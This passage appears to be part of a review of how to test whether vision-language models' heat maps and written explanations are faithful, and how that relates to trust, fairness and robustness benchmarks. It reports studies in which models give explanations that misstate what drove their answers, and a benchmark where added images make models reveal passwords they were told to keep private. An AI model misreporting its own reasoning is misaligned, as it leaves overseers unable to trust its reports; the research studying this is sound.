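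They trained two copies of MDETR, an earlier VLM design, on different images. For one copy, red squares appeared only to the left of the circle, so it could count all the red squares and ignore the circle. The other copy's images also had red squares on the wrong side as decoys, so this shortcut failed. Belsare and colleagues made more complex questions with two or three anchors, and added decoys that met all but one of the conditions.

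The training worked as intended. The shortcut model was always right on the kind of image it was trained on, but its accuracy fell to 49% on images with decoys. It scored 8% on one type of counting question with two anchors, but still scored 100% on the simplest questions, such as whether there is any red circle. The other model, which learned the relations, scored at least 98% in every category.

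Since the two models work differently, a faithful method should produce different maps for them. Belsare and colleagues tested three methods designed to explain how image and text combine, and measured the share of heat that fell on the targets and anchors. For MultiViz, the share was about 44% for both models. For MultiSHAP, it was 61.6% for the model that uses relations and 68.9% for the shortcut model. DIME spread its heat so widely that it often covered the right objects by accident. Belsare and colleagues conclude that none of the three can reveal the shortcut.

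These percentages don't fully support that conclusion, because each model was explained on a different kind of image. The shortcut model's images had no decoys, so the red squares it counted were the true targets. Even a perfectly faithful map would put nearly all its heat on the "right" objects, so MultiSHAP's higher score isn't a sign of failure. A fair test would use the same images with decoys for both models and measure the heat on the decoys.

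For the relational model alone, MultiSHAP outlined objects fairly well but also highlighted the decoys. MultiViz's hot areas had less than 10% overlap with the correct objects in every category, a poor result for such simple images.

Even here, the answer key is less certain than Belsare and colleagues claim, because it shows which objects satisfy the question but not necessarily which ones the model had to process. They argue that decoys don't belong in the explanation because changing one can never change the answer. Deleting a decoy does leave the answer the same, but moving a red square from the right of the circle to the left adds one to the count. To answer correctly, a model may have to examine each red square and reject those on the wrong side, so some heat on the decoys could be faithful.

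Belsare and colleagues also tested methods that give a single number for how much a prediction depends on combining image and text. One of them, EMAP, approximates the model's predictions as the sum of an image part and a text part, and attributes the difference to interaction. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, which Belsare and colleagues call a hallucination. However, the shortcut needs both inputs, because the question determines which colour and shape to count. They also expect interaction to grow with the number of anchors, but for the relational model, EMAP's figure fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three. The figure from another method, InterSHAP, fell from 0.921 to 0.629. These falls are a problem for the methods if more anchors always mean a larger share of interaction, but the test assumes that they do.

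Belsare and colleagues tested the methods on flat grids rather than natural images, and they acknowledge that the grids lack the noise and complexity of real scenes. They also applied the methods to a model trained specially for the task. Qwen3-VL-30B, a more recent general-purpose VLM, answered only 28% of one set of two-anchor counting questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would do on a current VLM that can solve the problem. If a method fails on coloured shapes, there is reason to doubt it on photographs, but Nishankar and colleagues' results suggest that it may behave differently on another network. Success on the grids would be even weaker evidence of how a method does on photographs, because a photograph seldom comes with a complete list of the objects that determine the answer.

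## Testing whether a written explanation is faithful

Most current VLMs explain their answers in sentences instead of heat maps. A model may write out its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought, or reasoning trace) or justify the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

Deletion and insertion tests can't be applied directly to a written explanation, because they need a score for every patch. A sentence such as "the shadows are short" has no scores. It may refer to several patches at once, and the next sentence may be a step of logic that appears nowhere in the input. Gradients could supply scores, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls such checks "nearly impossible" for large language models, which have billions of parameters and are often proprietary. Even with the scores, the tester would still have to decide whether the sentence agrees with them.

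### Three questions about one explanation

In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a VLM is shown a photograph of a building with a clock on it and asked what period of the day the photograph shows. It picks "noon" from four options, but the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions the clock but not the time on it, and adds that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. A tester can ask three separate questions about this explanation.

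- Does the image support it? This is grounding. The clock is there, but the shadows don't show a midday sun.
- Does it support the answer? A sun at its peak is a reason to say "noon", though it hardly rules out early afternoon.
- Does it report what produced the answer? This is faithfulness. The model may have picked "noon" because that is a common answer to such questions, and found the clock and the shadows afterwards.

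A reader can answer the first question by looking at the photograph and the second by reading the explanation. The third is about the model, so a reader can't answer it from the explanation.

Researchers use "faithful" both for an explanation that matches the input and for one that matches how the model reached its decision. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write that faithful reasoning in medical VLMs requires a visible match between the written reasons and the visual evidence. They had experts annotate 12,000 medical images with boxes linking each reasoning step to a region, and found that training on these images improved grounding. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call agreement with the input "input faithfulness" and agreement with the model's decision process "reasoning faithfulness",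 and report that many researchers confuse the two.

### Visual fidelity and contrastiveness

He and colleagues have a score for each of the first two questions. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether there is a clock on the building. A second model, GPT-4o by default, answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, and the explanation of "noon" gets 0.50.

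Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation favours the chosen answer over the others. The program hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation, giving a masked text $P$. It then estimates the probability that $P$ implies each option $h_j$, with $h_0$ the model's choice:

$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{\Pr(P \text{ implies } h_0)}{\sum_j \Pr(P \text{ implies } h_j)}$$

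In the example, the probability is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and about 0.01 for morning. The score is 0.57, because the text supports "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon".

Both scores are meant to help people who can't see the image decide whether to believe an answer. He et al. tested the scores on three VLMs, with 500 questions from each of three datasets. The product of the two scores averaged 0.161 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.100 for the best of three older scores. But for GPT-4o's answers about photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, the product was higher for wrong answers. In a user study, showing the product next to the explanation raised people's accuracy at judging the VLM's answers by 11.1 percentage points.

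Neither score tests the third question, because neither calculation involves the model that wrote the explanation. A model that guessed "afternoon" from the wording of the question and then described the clock correctly could score 1 on both. Another model that read the clock and wrote the same words would get the same scores. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) also point out that both scores start from what the explanation contains, so they miss important things in the image that it leaves out. They add a third score for the share of relevant visual concepts that the text mentions, but this doesn't measure how the model reached its answer either.

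### Changing the input or the reasoning

Researchers can test the third question most directly by changing the details cited as decisive in the explanation and checking whether the model's answer changes. In the clock example, a tester could erase the clock and lengthen the shadows. The tester has to change both, because either one alone might be enough for the model to answer "noon". If the model still answers "noon", it didn't need either of them, and the explanation was wrong about the reason. If the answer changes, the explanation passes the test, although a clumsy edit could also have confused the model.

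Another test inserts a cue and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The tester adds "I think the answer is morning" to the question. If the model switches its answer to "morning" and cites the soft light but not the suggestion, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that a model may not recognise the cue as an influence, and so can't be expected to report it. Someone also has to judge whether the explanation mentions the cue in other words.

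In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced tests for reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The tests cut the reasoning short, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't use the reasoning to produce it. But a capable model may recover from these changes or answer correctly from the question alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why some studies have found more accurate models to be less faithful.

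An answer that follows the damaged reasoning is ambiguous too, as *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues for medical VLMs. Suppose a model writes that a chest scan shows no fluid and concludes that the patient is healthy. A tester changes "no fluid" to "fluid", and the conclusion changes to match. The reasoning may have produced the conclusion, or the model may defer to whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* calls this the "deference confound" and considers it dominant in medical settings with images and text. Its tests therefore make clinically meaningful edits while controlling where the text comes from. If the model changes its answer just as readily when the same sentence comes from a user, the change is weak evidence that the model relies on its own reasoning. The paper also notes that work such as S-Chain improves the reasoning that models write without testing whether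 the answer depends on it.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of these tests, along with a measure of their own, on the same 11 text-only language models. The table shows the percentage of 100 responses that counted as faithful under each of five tests. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change | Counts as faithful if | LLaMA 2-7B | LLaMA 2-7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
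|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words inserted into the input | the answer stays, or the explanation mentions the words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| A suggested answer | the model doesn't adopt it, or mentions it | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | the answer changes | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| A mistake added to the reasoning | the answer changes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning reworded | the answer stays | 47 | 71 | 100 |

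The chat version of LLaMA is more faithful than the original by two of these tests and less faithful by the other three. The changes hardly affect GPT-2's answers, so it scores 100% on two tests where a stable answer counts as faithful and 0% on the two where a changed answer does.

### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

The measure that Parcalabescu and Frank propose, CC-SHAP, needs no edits of this kind. It calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two. The contributions are Shapley values. To get one, the program hides different subsets of the input and averages how much the model's probability for its output changes when a given token is added back. The number of subsets doubles with every token, so the program samples them. It rescales the values so that their sizes add up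 to one, and averages them over the words of the output. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the same pattern of contributions, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite patterns. With invented numbers for the clock photograph, the calculation looks like this:

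| | Clock | Shadows | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "noon" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the explanation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.16 and each square root is 0.6, so CC-SHAP is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. The image accounted for 20% of the contributions to the answer but 80% of those to the explanation.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found a smaller gap in the same direction in all four VLMs they tested. On one set of picture questions, text made up 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answers. Across their tasks, text contributed 1 to 30 percentage points less to explanations than to answers, and the drop was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for justifications written after it. On multiple-choice questions about captions, CC-SHAP was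 negative for three of the models and positive for the newest, mPLUG-Owl3. All four models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not describe current systems.

Parcalabescu and Frank treat similar contributions as necessary for a faithful explanation, which seems too strict. To write the word "shadows", a model has to use the patches that show them, even if they played only a small part in the choice of "noon". Some of the difference may therefore come from writing a description. Parcalabescu and Frank also say that nobody can specify exactly how large the contributions should be.

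Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the edit-based tests on three of the VLMs. On questions with free-form answers, the results were mostly 0% or 100%, because the tests can't tell a changed answer from a reworded one. One model first said that a horse was "on the sidewalk" and, after the edit, answered "city intersection", which was more accurate. They conclude that people can't judge whether the model meant the same thing both times.

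### Do models know which input they needed?

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, largely avoid this problem by having the model predict a specific answer. They give it one of two inputs and ask for its answer, the answer it would give with both, and whether the input it has is sufficient. Then they supply both inputs and see what it answers. In another part of the study, they give the model both inputs, ask what it would have answered from each one alone, and check those predictions too.

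The researchers tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on three datasets. The mm-IMDb dataset asks for the genres of 300 films, given each film's plot summary and poster. IsoBench presents the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. Its two tasks here are to decide whether a function is even, odd or neither, and to calculate how much can flow through a network. GoldenView has 55 driving questions with photographs from six cameras. The researchers split the cameras into two sets of three, so the model lacks half the cameras instead of the text or the image.

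The table shows medians across the models and the missing-input conditions. The last column covers only the eight open models and shows the share of answers that changed when a request for the self-report was added to the ordinary prompt and the input stayed the same.

| Task | Predicted change with both inputs | Actual change | Change from the self-report prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
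| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Network flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 17.4% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 19.0% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two the answers never changed. For the mathematical problems, a prediction of no change is reasonable in principle because both versions contain the same information. But nearly all the models read the text better than the picture, and their predictions didn't reflect that.

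The last column makes the 70.1% less impressive. The film answers are lists of genres, and adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. If different instructions alone alter 60% of the lists, adding any poster, even an irrelevant one, would probably change many of them. Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison for the open models with the ordinary prompt on both sides, and the median was still 60.6%. They also counted lists with a large overlap as the same, which gave 62.9%. These checks show that the models underestimate how often their answers will change but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how much of the change comes from the content of the missing input. Adding another film's poster would have given a useful comparison.

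When a model called its input insufficient on the film task, its answer changed 77.6% of the time. Javadov and colleagues describe such statements as precise, but answers changed about 70% of the time overall, so random warnings would have been right almost as often. More seriously, the models had given a warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed.

After answering, the models also overstated how often a single input was enough to produce their answer. On the film task, they stated in 14.3% of cases that neither the plot nor the poster alone would have led to their answer, but this was actually true in 38.0% of cases.

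The driving questions show that an explanation can correctly identify the evidence for an answer but misstate what the model's answer depended on. GoldenView's annotators marked the camera view that supports each answer. GPT-5.6 Terra named the set of cameras with that view as the only one sufficient for its answer on 65.4% of the annotated questions. Its behaviour showed that set to be the only sufficient one on just 15.4%, because it usually gave the same answer from either set of cameras.

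Javadov and colleagues call this dataset "a targeted probe rather than a headline number". Each question is worth 1.8 points, and the front camera provides the decisive view in 38 of the 52 questions with an annotated view. A model that always named the set with the front camera would therefore match the annotation on at least 73% of those questions.

The prompts may have lowered the predicted changes, because they included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that instruction for two of the models raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual 68.8%. The main results also come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. The researchers could repeat the test with it on for only two small models, and the overall gap hardly changed.

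### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank make a more basic objection. They argue that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. The tests compare a model's outputs, or at most how much each input contributed to them, and never examine the computation that led to the answer. A model could compute its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still agree.

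Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning may leave the same knowledge available inside the model. Tutek and colleagues therefore change the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. However, this tests an altered model, as do heat-map tests that retrain the network.

A common defence of written explanations is that they are useful if they help people predict what the model will do, however the model computes its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by having a second model predict the first one's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. This is good evidence that the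 explanations contain information about the model's behaviour.

This is compatible with the results of Javadov and colleagues, who also judge explanations by behaviour and make no claim about internal computation. An explanation can be better than none and still leave most of the errors in place, and a model can be informative about some of its habits while giving too much weight to the evidence in front of it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the results depend heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that such explanations "cannot generally be trusted". A good average on one task is therefore weak evidence that an explanation on another task is faithful.

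Judging faithfulness by behaviour also requires the behaviour to be stable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, like answers, can vary from run to run, so a single run can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. Javadov and colleagues found that, among the open models, the request lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on the network problems when the model had both inputs. They note that their results describe how models behave when asked to explain themselves.

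## Why a faithful explanation does not make a model trustworthy

Even a perfect test of heat maps or written explanations would show only that an explanation matches the model. Vatsa and colleagues hope for more from faithfulness tests, which they give as an example of how to ensure that people can trust and rely on a model's decisions while avoiding harmful biases.

### The argument from faithfulness to trust

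They don't spell out their reasoning, but it seems to run like this:

- People should rely on a model only if its decisions deserve trust.
- To judge whether the decisions deserve trust, people need to know how the model makes them.
- Explanations show how the model makes them.
- Faithfulness tests measure whether the explanations are accurate, so such tests are a basic need.

*Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a decision to hand a task to the model, and calls that trust appropriate when the user's view of the model matches what it can do.

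The premise that people need to know how a model decides is much weaker. A pharmacist can rely on a set of scales without understanding the mechanism if someone has checked it against known weights. A tester can likewise measure a VLM's error rates for each group, and its accuracy under attack, from inputs and outputs alone. Such tests cover only the conditions the tester thought of, however, and a VLM answering open-ended questions will encounter many others. Knowing how the model decides would help predict what it does in those conditions. Explanations are therefore valuable where other evidence is thin, but they are not always necessary.

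Explanations also show less than the argument assumes. A heat map shows where in an image the evidence is, but not what information the model used from there. At the other extreme, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a list of all a classifier's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation that nobody could understand.

The phrase "basic need" could mean that faithful explanations are sufficient for trustworthiness (every model that has them is trustworthy), necessary for it (every trustworthy model has them), or useful as evidence of it (what they show should change someone's estimate of the model). Vatsa and colleagues don't claim that faithful explanations are sufficient, since they discuss bias and robustness separately and want both studied. The risk is that a developer who reports a good faithfulness score will let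 readers assume the model is also fair and robust.

### A faithful map of a bad model

Suppose a VLM checks photographs for identity cards and rejects many people because they have dark skin. Its heat map highlights only the skin of the face and neck. When a tester hides the highlighted patches, the model's confidence in "reject" falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and when the tester restores only those patches, it returns to 0.90. The explanation passes both tests of faithfulness, but the model rejects 40% of the acceptable photographs of dark-skinned people and 4% of the others, so it fails any reasonable test of fairness.

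A higher faithfulness score wouldn't help the people the model rejects. Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, so a developer can raise the score by changing only the method that draws the explanation map. The model's parameters and rejections would stay the same. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough to make a model trustworthy.

### A misleading map of a good model

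Suppose another model has equal error rates across groups and withstands every strong attack testers have tried. Its developer presents a heat map that highlights a corner of the background, but hiding that corner doesn't change the model's output, so the map is unfaithful. Replacing it with a faithful map would again not change any of the model's decisions.

Whether this model counts as trustworthy depends partly on the definition of trustworthiness. If the definition includes explainability, the model automatically falls short on that part, and faithful explanations are necessary only because the definition requires them. If trustworthy means that someone can rely on the model's decisions, the model may well qualify.

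A misleading heat map can lead people to overrule a model when its decision is sound. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), a paper on explaining networks through human concepts, describes an experiment in which 50 people used heat maps to judge whether a picture or its caption mattered more to a network. The networks relied much more on the picture, but people were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

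### Faithful to the image or to the model

*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) seems to offer direct evidence that faithfulness and fairness do not always occur together. The study tested 15 VLMs on 1,343 pairs of images and open-ended questions. The images came from news feeds, and annotators labelled the age, gender, race, occupation or sport of the people shown. Each model had to give an answer and a rationale of two or three sentences. GPT-4o then scored the responses for bias and faithfulness, among other things, on scales up to 100.

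Narayanan and colleagues conclude that higher faithfulness doesn't guarantee lower bias. Phi-4 had the highest faithfulness score, 81.7, and a bias score of 17.1. Qwen2.5-VL was less faithful, at 69.0, but much less biased, at 9.5. Across all 15 models, the more faithful ones tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.52 calculated from the published scores. Because there are so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the tendency may be weak or due to chance.

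However, the scoring instructions define faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the source material supports, which is a measure of grounding. GPT-4o received only the image, the question and the response, with no information about how the model had produced that response. The study therefore can't show whether models with faithful explanations are fairer.

It does suggest that a model can describe a picture accurately and still add a stereotype. The bias score is meant to be the share of an answer's opinions that are biased, so a factually accurate answer can still score as biased. Caution may also explain part of the pattern. Narayanan and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL avoids explicit statements about people's demographic group, which lowers its bias but makes its answers less informative. They ran no significance tests, and the same language model judged both properties,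 so an error in its judgement could affect both scores.

The word "faithful" has at least four uses in this literature:

| Faithful to | What the tester compares | Where the word has this sense |
|---|---|---|
| The image | The claims in an answer with the picture | Narayanan and colleagues; Le-Duc and colleagues |
| The model's computation | An explanation with what produced the answer | Liu and colleagues' violation test |
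| The model's behaviour | An explanation with the model's answers to other inputs | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*; many tests of written explanations |
| Real use | A test question with the questions people ask about images | DatologyAI's work on benchmarks |

In the identity-card example, the model might write that it rejected a photograph because the person isn't looking at the camera. If the person is looking away, this explanation is faithful to the image, but it is unfaithful to the model's computation if the model actually rejected the photograph because of skin colour. If the model instead wrote "because the person has dark skin", the explanation would be faithful to both the image and the computation, but the decision would be just as unfair.

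### How robustness can spoil a faithfulness test

A faithfulness score can depend on other properties of the model. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiLRP* that robustness can make one common test of faithfulness useless. HiLRP, their method for drawing heat maps, extends AttnLRP to newer transformer designs. They compared it with 14 other methods on ten image classifiers.

The test is faithfulness correlation, which compares heat-map scores with the effect of hiding pixels. If a network copes well with missing regions, hiding even an important region barely changes the output, and the test has little to detect. A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Let $\sigma_s$ be the spread of output changes that comes from real differences in importance, and $\sigma_e$ the spread from anything else, such as the network's reaction to the edges of the hidden area. If the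 two are independent, a perfect map would get a correlation of

$$r = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

When $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ are equal, $r$ is 0.71. If robustness shrinks $\sigma_s$ to a tenth of $\sigma_e$, $r$ for the same perfect map falls to 0.10, and a mediocre map would be hard to tell from it.

Nishankar and colleagues tested 118 combinations of model and method, and the average correlations were all close to zero. Methods whose heatmaps concentrated on the object scored no better than the others. The averages span exactly the same range as those in the 13-method benchmark by Nishankar and a different team, so the two papers probably share measurements and shouldn't count as independent findings.

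They call these averages noise because scores for single images vary much more, with a typical standard deviation of 0.23. But an average should be compared with its standard error, which would be about 0.023 over the 100 images in their full comparison. By that measure, the highest average, 0.085, is well above zero. Their practical point still holds, because correlations this small are a poor basis for choosing a method. Their explanation for the low scores is less well supported, because the main experiments don't compare networks that differ only in how well they cope with masking, and hiding too few pixels at a time could produce the same result.

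The low scores may also be correct as a measure of necessity. If the model gives the same answer without a region, that region wasn't necessary, and a map that marks it as crucial is misleading. But redundant evidence can still contribute to an answer. Shapley values, which CC-SHAP also uses, give such evidence credit, and Nishankar and colleagues use agreement with them as one replacement test. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.417, compared with 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On two other networks, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

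Their other replacement is conservation, which requires the scores in a map to add up to the output they explain. It revealed a fault that localization had missed. When they ran AttnLRP on EfficientViT-B2 without rules for the network's newer parts, the scores added up to zero, yet the highest-scoring point fell on the object in 93% of images. But conservation can't establish faithfulness either, because a map that put the whole score on one random pixel would pass. HiLRP's maps added up to between 13% and 77% of the output on the five networks in this comparison.

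An older study found another way in which robustness and faithfulness tests get mixed up. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, compared six heat-map methods on a standard network, one trained on noisy images and one designed to track its own uncertainty. On 5,000 small photographs, deletion and insertion ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. The rank correlations, calculated from the published rankings, were −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. Integrated gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion for the standard network, while Grad-CAM did the reverse. (The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the first layer of the network, although people normally use a late one.)

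Nielsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the replaced pixels. They instead add a faint copy of the heat map to the image repeatedly, and take a faster fall in accuracy as a sign of a more faithful map. This avoids gaps in the image but makes the test resemble an adversarial attack. A network that resists small changes will lose less accuracy, so its maps can look less faithful for that reason alone. The researchers scale the results against random noise, but resisting noise is different from resisting a chosen change.

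The robust networks showed no general gain in faithfulness, although other work had found that such networks produce more plausible maps. A buyer who judged the maps by how plausible they look could therefore overestimate how faithful a robust model's explanations are.

### Whether faithful maps help people

Faithfulness scores would be a convenient substitute for slower user studies if they predicted which explanations help people. Colin and colleagues tested whether they do, using 1,150 people recruited online, of whom 723 passed the checks for inclusion. Participants had to learn how an image classifier behaves and predict its answers, including the wrong ones.

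Each person saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice more. One group got no heat maps. Six groups each got maps from a different method while learning, and a control group got maps that marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. Nobody saw a map while predicting, because a map might give the answer away without teaching anything about the classifier.

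A method's usefulness score is the accuracy of the group that saw its maps divided by the accuracy of the group that saw none, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1.20 means people with maps predicted correctly 20% more often than people without them. In the three tasks, one classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, another separated two families of leaves, and the third confused two species of fox. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

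| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

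Colin and colleagues then compared the methods' usefulness with their faithfulness, measured by deletion, and found a weak and possibly negative relation. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Deletion scores also did not predict that every method would fail on the fox task.

This is good evidence against using a deletion score as a stand-in for usefulness. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because the deletion score may measure it poorly, and six methods on three tasks give only 18 points to compare. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, also reports that automated quality scores typically diverge from results with people.

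A study can also miss an explanation's benefit because of its design. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) warns that simple labelling tasks are prone to lucky guesses and may be too insensitive to detect a benefit. This could apply to the fox task, which offered two answers, although the same design detected benefits on the other tasks. Asking people whether a map helped them would be a poor alternative, because *Debiased-CAM* also notes that users tend to trust explanations too much, even wrong ones.

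All the classifiers in the experiment were much simpler than a current VLM. Chiatti and colleagues report that studies of trust in VLMs rarely involve users directly, and their own study was a pilot workshop with eight participants.

### What a faithful explanation can expose

The husky task is also the best evidence for the survey's suggestion. If most wolves in a test set stand on snow and most huskies on grass, a classifier that uses only the ground will score very well, and its accuracy will not reveal that it misclassifies huskies on snow. A faithful heat map highlights the snow, and people can learn from it. In the second round, participants with Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% without maps. Fel (2024), one of the experimenters, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps are of little use in complex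 cases but sufficient to identify biases in simpler ones.

A better outcome test, with photographs of huskies on snow, would reveal the same fault, but someone has to think of it first. An explanation map can suggest which photographs to collect, so outcome tests can't easily replace explanations when nobody has guessed what the shortcut is.

The more faithful a map is, the more a tester can learn from it about whether a model uses a forbidden feature. Suppose that 10% of models use the feature. A good method highlights it for 90% of these models and 5% of the others, so seeing it highlighted should raise the tester's estimate that the model uses it from 10% to 67%. If a poor method highlights it for 50% of the models that use it and 40% of the rest, the estimate should rise only to 12%. Whether a faithful map raises or lowers trust in the model depends on what it highlights.

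A map also can't reveal a fault unless the fault corresponds to a distinct region of the image. The snow and the dog occupy different regions, but skin colour, expression and lighting all appear on the same face. A faithful map that highlights the face doesn't show which of them the model used. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes for this reason. The highlighted regions of the two species looked alike, and across their tasks, maps were less useful when those regions were more similar. To confirm the suspicion in the identity-card case, a tester would need pairs of images that differ only in skin colour.

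Someone must then recognise the highlighted feature as a problem. A person can easily see that snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf, but may accept a highlighted hairstyle or headscarf without realising that it stands in for a demographic group. A pattern in one heat map may be a coincidence, so the reader needs to see it across many images. If nothing in a map looks suspicious, that rules out little beyond the features the reader thought to look for.

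Finally, the benefit depends on what people do with the discovery. A tester who sees that the heat map highlights the snow can test the model on photographs of huskies on snow and wolves on grass, and count the errors. The tester needs that count to judge how serious the fault is, because a heat map doesn't give an error rate. The developer can then retrain the model on more varied photographs, or the buyer can decide not to use it in winter.

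## Attempts at a common framework

It is impractical for a buyer to run separate tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, and the results are hard to combine. Since 2024, several teams have built broad benchmarks that test many models for several properties using the same data and rules. These benchmarks are the closest so far to the framework that Vatsa and colleagues asked for, but they provide some of the six parts of a standard much better than others.

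### Four broad benchmarks

*VHELM* (2024), from Stanford University and three partners, gathers existing datasets and runs every model on them in the same way. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiTrust-X, which extends the team's earlier benchmark, MultiTrust. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that generate images as well as models that read them, and *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for video.

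| | VHELM | MMDT | MultiTrust-X | VMDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity, safety | Safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, robustness to attacks, robustness to unfamiliar data | Truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy | Safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, robustness to attacks |
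| Test data | 21 existing datasets | A new set for each property | 28 datasets, 8 of them new | A new set for each property |
| Text-writing models | 22 | 10 (in the safety tests) | 30 | 19 |
| Scoring | Share of head-to-head comparisons won | Scores for each property | Mean of ten scores | Mean over the properties |

None of the four lists explainability among its properties, so a model could top all four rankings while giving false reasons for every answer. "Truthfulness" in MultiTrust-X and "hallucination" in the other two are close to grounding, since they concern whether a model's claims are correct and fit the picture or the request.

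They also test different things under the same names. In *VHELM*, robustness means coping with typing errors, sketches, unusual images and misleading questions, while VMDT tests it with inputs that an attack has optimised to cause errors. Fairness in *VHELM* includes answering equally well when a question is in African-American English. MMDT and VMDT add "overkill fairness", which penalises a model for sacrificing historical accuracy for diversity. *VHELM* concedes that its African-American English test could equally count as a robustness test, since it checks whether a change of wording affects the answer.

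### MultiTrust-X

MultiTrust-X has 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs. It tests five properties, each divided into two parts. Robustness, for instance, covers unfamiliar kinds of image and deliberate attacks, and safety covers toxic content and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Zhang and colleagues convert every result to a scale from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the scores for the ten parts.

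Its most original test pairs a task that needs only text with an irrelevant picture. In one task, the prompt contains several people's passwords, an instruction to keep them private and then a request for one of them. The pictures are random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs, and results are averaged over three pictures of each kind. The table gives the percentage of requests that each of three models refused.

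| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant image | With a relevant image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-L2 | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |

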